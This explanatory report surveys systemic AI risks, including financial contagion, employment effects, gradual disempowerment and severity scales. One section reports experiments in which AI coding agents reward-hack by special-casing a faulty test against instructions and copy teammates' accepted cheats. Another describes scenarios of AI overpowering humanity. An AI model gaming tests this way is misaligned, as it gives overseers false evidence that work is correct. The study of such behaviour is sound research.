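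In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis, identified four main dangers from AI: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets moving together, cyberattacks, and weak models, data or governance. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeats these and adds a danger specific to AI agents, which may be connected to a bank's databases, its other software and other agents. A compromised or faulty agent can disrupt all of them, and agents that each work correctly may still interact in ways nobody foresaw. The FSB has since finalised its 12 recommended practices, which are voluntary.

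By late August the FSB's most urgent concern was cyberattacks. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks of the most advanced AI models. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also warned that finance's dependence on a few technology suppliers could undermine confidence across the whole market (Seers, 2026). For example, if an attack on one supplier shuts three banks, customers of a fourth may withdraw their money because they do not know whether it uses the same supplier.

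Losses could also spread through the finances of the AI industry, even if every model worked perfectly. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey on the growing cross-investment between AI companies and very large technology firms. A chip maker that owns part of an AI company and also sells it chips would lose both an investment and a customer if that company failed. The FSB (2026) adds that high prices, optimism about AI and increased borrowing to buy shares could together make a market fall worse. The three-bank arithmetic applies directly here because the links and losses are financial.

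The case for the other channels rests mostly on reasoning from past crises, with little direct evidence so far. In June 2026 the FSB found little sign that firms used generative AI for fully autonomous trading. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) cites a suggestion by Adrian, the co-inventor of CoVaR and by then at the International Monetary Fund, that AI-driven trading may have played a part when share prices plunged in Japan and the United States on 5 August 2024. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put more weight on investors rushing to close positions funded with borrowed yen. Both explanations could be true, since automated trading can speed up a sale that starts for other reasons.

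### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Money is only one thing that can pass along a link. AI agents that read one another's work can also pass on ways of behaving, including bad ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six advanced commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, which means fixing the design and main analysis in advance. (The total counts an agent again in each round it took part in.)

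Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote a program that added correctly except when given 2 and 2, for which it returned 5. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

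#### From one agent to the next

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated, although the record was still empty and no one had planted a cheat in it. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the check would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams with an empty record and were not given it.

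Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and changed only its description in the record. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission and to learn a method that passes from the program itself, whatever its label. If so, rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

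Some models resisted copying cheats more than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

#### Networks of 256 agents

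To study a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on one OpenAI model. Each agent could see six neighbours' programs from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those with none.

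On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this. It had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the 191 unplanted agents in a network, so most of the first 11 per cent had not seen its program. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Honest agents' failures may therefore have started many of the cheats that others then copied.

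On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheater and a set of links were not enough to start a cascade. Something about the task also mattered.

Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the honest agents posted messages saying that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the messages. The timing of a warning also mattered in a team experiment, where 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the record had not labelled it.

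#### From the laboratory to real organisations

The experiments with edited records are the best evidence that seeing cheating causes agents to copy it, because the agents' situations differed only in what the record contained. The comparison between 44 and 2 per cent is weaker evidence, since Vaid did not randomly assign agents to have cheating neighbours. Together, they show that cheating can spread between agents even when their underlying models never change and their instructions forbid it. A company that tests one agent by itself could miss this spread.

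The experiments cannot show how often cheating spreads between agents in practice. Every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and most experiments began with a planted cheat. All the agents in a large network used the same model, so the study does not show whether cheating would spread as easily through a network of different models. Real companies may also hide their most important tests, restrict what agents can read, or have people review the work. But a popular code library may have thousands of users, far more than the six neighbours an agent had in the study, and a bad example in it could reach them all in one step.

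The networks most closely resemble a single company with many agents. For cheating to spread to another company, that company's agents would have to see the first company's work, for instance in public code or in a product that both use. The harm would then depend on the second company, since a cheat that returns a wrong answer to a test may do no damage in one program but corrupt the accounts in another.

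### The missing map

A bank supervisor with access to confidential records can list who has lent to whom, but nobody has a comparable list of which organisations depend on which AI models. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that many financial authorities are still at an early stage of monitoring risks from AI adoption, and other sectors have less practice at tracing links between firms.

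A list of contracts would show which suppliers an industry uses, but not necessarily which AI models their products depend on. Suppose an industry buys its claims software from five suppliers with equal market shares. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of the shares, which gives 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, a fairly diverse market. But if four of the suppliers use the same AI model and the fifth uses a different one, the index for models is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A firm that buys from two suppliers may therefore still depend on one model. The FSB warns that suppliers sometimes replace the model inside a product without telling their customers, so a firm may also not know when the models it depends on change.

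The FSB (2025) proposes direct and indirect indicators of AI adoption, and considers how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could switch. EU law already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which could be a starting point for mapping these dependencies. The register would also need to record which model each product uses and what would stop working if that model failed. For example, if one bank used a model to approve payments and another used the same model to summarise meetings, only the first could pass a failure on to its customers within minutes.

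A map shows where failures could travel, but records of past failures would show where they have. Gupta and colleagues point out that financial firms report AI trading incidents to regulators in confidence, so public databases lack many of them. They propose a shared database for regulators, which would leave out the time of each incident to protect business secrets. That would make it much less useful for studying cascades, because nobody could tell which failure came first. (They tested the design on 2,999 artificial incidents, so the patterns they found say little about real markets.)

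### Reserves other than money

Capital works as a reserve in banking because it can absorb any kind of loss and supervisors can measure it in the same unit as the loss. An organisation that depends on AI may have staff who can still do the work by hand, an older system it can switch back on, or a contract with a second supplier, but these reserves have no common unit.

For a failure that stops a service, time could serve as the unit. A hospital might compare how long it can manage without a model with how long it would need to replace it:

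shortfall = time needed to restore the service − time the organisation can manage without it

If the hospital's staff can sort referrals by hand for three days and installing a replacement model takes ten, the shortfall is seven days. As with SRISK, the relevant shortfall is the one in a general crisis. If hundreds of hospitals lose the same model at once, the engineers who install replacements will be busy, and the wait may grow from ten days to 20. The shortfall would then be 17 days, even though the hospital itself has not changed. Such a measure would fit with Bailey's emphasis, in the FSB's account of the August letter, on firms' ability to respond and recover and on the resilience of their main technology suppliers.

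Organisations could test such figures by switching a model off for a day. Untested figures may be far too high, because staff who have relied on a model for years may have forgotten how to do the work or may have left.

Time is a poor measure when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers. A bank's default is obvious to its creditors, but a lender may not notice for six months that its model underestimates the risk of certain loans. Staff who could take over within an hour can't help until somebody finds the error, and by then the lender has already made the bad loans. Money is a more useful reserve in that case. Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to adjust banks' capital requirements for the risks that AI adds. They also want regulators to adjust requirements for cash and easily sold assets, in case AI speeds up withdrawals. Extra capital would help the lender survive its losses,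 but it would not let a hospital sort referrals or a bank process payments while a model was down.

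## Society-wide change without a single incident

Some harms develop without any event that an incident database could record. People may gradually stop believing genuine news, or a government may attend less and less to its citizens. A lender whose model misjudges loans for six months can eventually list the bad loans and date the error, but these harms can't be listed or dated that way. They are ongoing conditions, like distress among chatbot users, but with no individual victims to count.

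### Harm without a countable victim

Smuha uses the term "societal harm" for a setback to an interest that everyone shares, and one of her examples is the manipulation of voters. Suppose a campaign uses AI to send a million voters misleading messages, each tailored to its reader, and wins narrowly. A voter who believed her message has lost little personally, since her single vote did not decide the result, and she may even be pleased with the outcome. Voters who received no message have no personal loss to report. These individual losses add up to almost nothing, even though the whole country has lost a fair election.

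Smuha argues that remedies for individual and collective harm are not always suitable for societal harm. An individual right belongs to one person, who may choose not to use it. A voter who agrees to share her data with an app consents only for herself, not for everyone else with a stake in the election. If she complains and wins, she may get compensation while the campaign keeps messaging other people. Combining many complaints in one lawsuit helps only if each claimant has a loss to add.

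The rights that Smuha would borrow from environmental law avoid this problem, because nobody has to prove a personal loss. People could go to court, demand information about AI systems and take part in public decisions about them. She also wants independent public monitoring of AI's effects on society. The two proposals depend on each other, because someone who sues over damage to elections still has to show that the damage occurred.

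### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Small societal harms might also add up to something much worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, developers build an AI system that is far more capable than people and whose goals conflict with human goals, and it overpowers humanity in a sudden, conclusive event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

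On the *accumulative* route, many smaller harms build up and interact. Researchers usually call these ethical or social risks, and they include manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. Together they weaken a society's ability to recover, until it crosses a critical threshold and an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity. People trust the official instructions, engineers from other regions come to help, and power returns within a week. Fifteen years later, people ignore official messages because they have seen faked ones, the grid company has replaced most of its engineers with AI tools that need electricity, and neighbouring regions no longer cooperate. The same attack now causes an outage that lasts for months. Investigators who looked only at the attack would miss most of why the outage lasted so long.

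*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents contributing. This makes the risk hard to attribute to any one company, and testing any one model would probably not reveal it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own institutions even if no AI system ever attacked anyone and nothing collapsed. Their argument has five steps:

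1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Competition pushes firms and governments to use it, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose their leverage. A strike has little force if machines can do the work, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to wage-earners.
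4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on lobbying and media, so voters find it harder to correct the economy through politics.
5. Eventually people can no longer win their influence back.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends in a breakdown, but in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy could grow quickly throughout. They think current trends and incentives could produce this scenario without a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

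#### Would institutions adapt?

Institutions have adapted to disruptive technology before. Industrialisation brought dangerous factories and child labour and, over several decades, unions, safety laws and public pensions. A defender of the disempowerment argument would reply that workers won those reforms while employers needed their labour and governments needed them as soldiers. If AI removes that need, the historical record provides little evidence about what would happen next.

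States that rely on oil revenue are perhaps the closest existing test, because they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The evidence is inconclusive, but it gives some reason to think that strong institutions can survive if they are in place first.

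*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment and distrust could lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in investment, and AI companies also need customers, electricity and working courts. A convincing scenario therefore needs a reason why the AI industry would escape the damage.

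#### Can anyone test the claims?

Both arguments are hard to refute. If a society recovers from a shock, someone who believes in accumulative risk can say that it has not yet reached the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is. The intermediate steps are easier to check. If resilience is declining, countries should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. If people are losing leverage, wages and strikes should matter less to governments in places where AI does more of the work. The model in *Dimensional Characterization* begins with AI displacing human labour, which governments already measure in detail.

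### Employment as a test case

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using an earlier study's estimates of how far language models could help with each occupation's tasks.

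Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. From a starting level of 100, that is a fall to 89 and a rise to 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below 110. The widely quoted 19 per cent is therefore a shortfall relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages rose by about 6 per cent.

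The French study counts hires instead of jobs. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) combined administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), they had a language model rate what AI could do in each occupation, taking account of expertise, physical presence and human contact. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But departures had also fallen, by 23 and 6 per cent respectively.

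A large fall in hiring can therefore leave the number of jobs almost unchanged. Suppose an exposed occupation and a less exposed one each have 1,000 young employees, and in a normal year 400 people join each occupation and 400 leave. With the French percentages, the exposed occupation would gain 288 people and lose 308, a net loss of 20. The less exposed one would gain 370 and lose 376, a net loss of six. The exposed occupation would hire 112 fewer people than normal, which matters a great deal to people looking for a first job, but its workforce would shrink by only 2 per cent. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

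Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Head Topics (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that total employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in jobs that AI is more likely to replace and in jobs where it is more likely to help.

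| Study | Workers | What it counts | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, aged 22–25 | Jobs | Same age, less exposed occupations | 19 per cent shortfall |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France, aged 21–29 | Permanent hires | Same age, least exposed occupations | Down 28 against 7.5 per cent |
| Mehdi and Frenette | Canada, all ages | Jobs | Occupations with other levels of exposure | Growth in all groups |

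These results conflict less than they seem to. In the American data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also grew, by about 4 per cent, so a study that pooled all ages would have found no decline either. Youth hiring in jobs with little exposure also fell in France, but this does not rule out an effect of AI, which would appear as a larger fall in the exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the American gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign that more young people were losing or leaving their jobs, which matches the French pattern.

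The American figure may still be too high for the country as a whole. Large firms and AI-exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the wider economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large census survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but diverge for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the divergence.

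AI use is hard to compare between countries. In a 2026 survey for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. In Canada, 35.9 per cent of workers had used it at work in the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*. A firm counts as a user even if only one department has tried the technology, so these figures do not show that France uses AI more than Canada.

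### Autonomy, trust and power

Human autonomy is the ability to make informed choices and act on them. No dataset tracks it the way payroll data track employment. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues find early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. They also report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness and less contact with other people.

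Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors in Poland became worse at finding bowel growths that can turn into cancer after their clinics introduced an AI tool. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the tool, but the later patients may also have differed from the earlier ones. The study covers one skill over a few months, so it does not show that a society is losing its ability to decide for itself.

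Researchers usually measure trust with surveys. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39 per cent of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025) found that 40 per cent of people trusted most news most of the time, the same share for the third year in a row. That stability is mildly reassuring because generative AI spread during those years, but surveys detect slow changes poorly. With 1,000 people in each of two surveys, a difference of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. If trust fell by half a point a year, two such surveys would need to be more than eight years apart to show it reliably, though larger or yearly surveys could detect the fall sooner.

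Lower trust is sometimes justified. If half the videos online are fake, people ought to believe fewer of them. A better indicator than trust is how well people can tell true reports from false ones. Suppose they once believed 70 per cent of true reports and 30 per cent of false ones, and now believe 50 per cent of true reports and still 30 per cent of false ones. The gap has halved from 40 percentage points to 20, entirely because they now reject more true reports.

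Indicators of power are more scattered. Economists can measure market concentration or the share of national income that goes to workers. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country's courts, elections and media freedom. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the United States, for example, labour's share of income fell markedly in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT was released.

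### What would show that AI was the cause?

To attribute a change to AI, researchers need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The simplest baseline is the level before AI arrived, but the result can depend heavily on the starting date. In the American data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points early in the pandemic and peaked in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points from that peak, which leaves it about 17 points below its level before the pandemic.

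Extending the earlier trend gives another answer. The relative position of these occupations fell by about 13 points in the 29 months before ChatGPT. At the same pace, it would have fallen by another 19 in the 43 months to June 2026, slightly more than it did, so the earlier trend would account for the whole decline without any effect from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic should have stopped once employment was back at its old level in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. This counts against a temporary boom as the explanation, but not against a long-term decline with some other cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK "beginning in 2022", a year in which ChatGPT was public for only one month.

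Comparison groups can rule out more alternative explanations. Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind, so a general slump in demand for those jobs is unlikely to explain the decline. The decline remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for interest rates. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is sharpest in the states that use AI most. One would expect these patterns if AI were responsible.

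Education is harder to account for. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' schooling, the smaller number is the better estimate. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that graduates learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their findings as causal. Mehdi and Frenette face similar uncertainty in Canada, where the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States could all have affected jobs. Companies' explanations do not settle the matter, because some may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French treasury (DG Trésor) still considers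 the net effect on total employment uncertain.

Researchers studying AI's effect on trust or the fairness of elections may have no comparison group. A builder is less exposed to AI at work than a translator, but both vote in the same elections and see the same faked videos. Researchers could instead compare places that adopt a product at different times. Suppose a company introduces AI news summaries in one region in January and in another a year later. Over that year, trust in news falls from 42 to 37 per cent in the first region and from 43 to 41 per cent in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −5 − (−2), or a fall of three percentage points.

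This comparison works only if trust would otherwise have changed in the same way in both regions. A local corruption scandal could account for the whole three points, so researchers would want several regions and several years of earlier surveys. If people in the second region read what people in the first share online, the product would affect trust there too, and the estimate would be too small. Companies could make the test much stronger by choosing at random which regions get a product first. Someone would also have to survey people before the launch, because nobody can measure afterwards how much they trusted the news before it.

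## Severity scales in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and AI

Even when researchers can measure a harm, they may disagree about how serious it is. A fall in youth employment and a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, have no common unit. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine all use severity scales, which sort events into ranked classes by how much harm they did or could do. Two recent scales for AI are modelled on these but are based on much less measurement.

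### Nuclear power

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public quickly how serious an event was. Severity is meant to rise about tenfold with each level, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

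| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | A worker receives more than the yearly radiation limit |
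| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component |

Assessors rate each event on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a facility, and weakened defence in depth. The highest of the three results becomes the event's rating. At Three Mile Island about half the reactor core melted but little harmful material escaped, so the accident's level 5 rating is based on the damage inside the plant.

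The defence-in-depth criterion covers near misses. Assessors look at which safety measures failed and judge "how close the event was to causing actual consequences", in the IAEA's words. A fire at Vandellòs disabled safety systems, and although no radiation escaped, the event was rated level 3, the highest this criterion allows.

Assessors grade large nuclear accidents by the amount of radioactive material released, because a prompt evacuation can keep radiation doses low even after a severe accident. They convert the release into the amount of iodine-131 that would be equally harmful. Level 5 begins at hundreds of terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second) and level 7 at several tens of thousands. An accident that causes a single death from radiation is rated at least level 4.

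The scale excludes military events, harm to patients from medical radiation and all malicious acts. A similar rule for AI would exclude fraud, cyberattacks and most other deliberate misuse of models.

### Would Fukushima be a 10.6?

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared INES scores with the cost of accidents. They collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the damage from each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. Only 72 of the accidents had an INES score, and the share with a score ranged from 74 per cent in Western Europe to 20 per cent in North America.

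The line that best fitted the scored accidents was

log₁₀(damage in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

Each extra level multiplies the expected damage by 10^0.43, or about 2.7, instead of by 10. Accidents at levels 3 and 4 did not differ significantly in cost. At level 7, the top of the scale, the line predicts damage of about $4.5 billion, but Fukushima cost roughly $160 billion. Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to lie on the line.

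The result shows that INES levels are a poor guide to cost, and that accidents at the top level can differ enormously in cost. It does not mean that assessors misapplied the scale, because INES has no financial criterion, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge. The cost of an accident also depends on the price of nearby land and on how many people the government relocates.

Wheatley and colleagues prefer a continuous scale with no upper limit, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. Its formula is M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the radiation released in terabecquerels, so a release of 5,000 terabecquerels has a magnitude of 5. Comparing the two scales, they found that the radiation released rose about fiftyfold with each INES level. This suggests that the largest releases have INES scores that are too low, although they had magnitudes for only 33 accidents.

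The continuous scale also has a weakness. It rates Three Mile Island between 7 and 8, close to Chernobyl, even though most of the release was noble gases, which disperse quickly and do little lasting harm. INES avoids this by converting releases into equivalent amounts of iodine. A scale based on a physical quantity still depends on someone's judgement about which quantity matters.

### Aviation

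Aircraft engineers grade each possible failure in advance by what it would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines how often regulators will allow that failure to occur.

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
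| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to cope; a few people may die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided this allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

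Suppose a part fails once in 10,000 hours and its failure would bring down the aircraft. With an independent backup, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. That is ten times the limit of one in a billion, so the designers need a more reliable part or a second backup.

Software is an exception, because engineers can't calculate how often a program will fail in the way they can for a pump. Regulators therefore do not ask for a failure rate. Instead, under the standard DO-178C, the severity class determines how carefully developers must work. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, covering work such as testing and review, compared with 26 if the worst effect would be minor.

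### Medicine

The most widely used scale for medication errors comes from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It grades an error by whether it reached the patient and what harm followed.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Conditions could have led to an error, but none occurred |
| B | The error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
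| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure that no harm followed |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, the error is in category B if a pharmacist notices it and in category I if nobody does and the patient dies. The doctor's mistake is the same in both cases, so a hospital that looks only at the worst categories will miss most of its chances to learn. The order near the top of the scale is also debatable, since an error that nearly kills a patient who then recovers completely ranks as more severe than one that leaves a patient permanently without the use of a kidney.

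The index does not cover probability or the number of patients, but it is easy to apply because staff usually know what happened to the patient. A chatbot provider usually does not know what happened to the user. If a user asks about a dose, gets a wrong answer and closes the window, the provider cannot tell whether the error belongs in category B or category I.

### Six Harm Severity Levels for AI

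*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold and estimate the probability and consequences of each path. In the AI version, assessors imagine how a system could cause harm and give each scenario a likelihood and one of six Harm Severity Levels. The levels have thresholds for deaths, financial damage and lost jobs, and descriptions of political, environmental and social harm.

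The thresholds for deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on). The upper bound of level *n* is the product of *n* consecutive Fibonacci numbers, starting with the eighth:

- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270

After rounding, levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at 20, 700 and 40,000 deaths. The steps keep growing, with level 5 beginning at 3.5 million deaths and level 6 at 500 million. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the growing steps reflect how AI harms can cascade from a local incident to a global disaster. But they chose where in the sequence to start so that the results would be practical. The formula is not based on accident data, and a different one might have served equally well.

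The table of levels also implies an exchange rate between lives and money, which one can check by dividing the thresholds.

| Level | Deaths from | Damage from | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
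| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The rate is $10 million per death at four levels but not at levels 4 and 6. At level 4, the most likely explanation is that the $40 billion threshold is missing a zero, since $400 billion would match the rate. Hurricane Katrina is listed as an example of level 3, which supports this reading, because its roughly $125 billion of damage would put it in level 4 if that level began at $40 billion.

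At $10 million each, the 500 million deaths at Level 6 would equal $5,000 trillion, roughly ten times the value of everything the world's households own. No financial loss could be that large, so deaths and dollars have to stop being equivalent somewhere near the top of the scale.

The thresholds for jobs contain another apparent mistake. Through level 4, one death corresponds to about 300 people out of work for a year or more. At that ratio, level 5 should begin at about a billion people, but the table gives 15,000, fewer than the 200,000 at level 3. An assessor who used the column as printed could place the closure of a few large factories at level 5, the same level as the Second World War.

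Both thresholds in California's SB 53, 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage, would fall within level 2.

### The judgement of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to the group's most famous member. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

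The levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic, with thresholds or descriptions for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms. For example, substantial harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

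For each risk they knew about, experts distributed 100 points across the five levels to show how likely each level was in the next five years. If an expert gave 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, the average severity would be 3.45 (0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5), with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

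These five risks had the highest average severity, all between 3.44 and 3.49:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5 and 10% |

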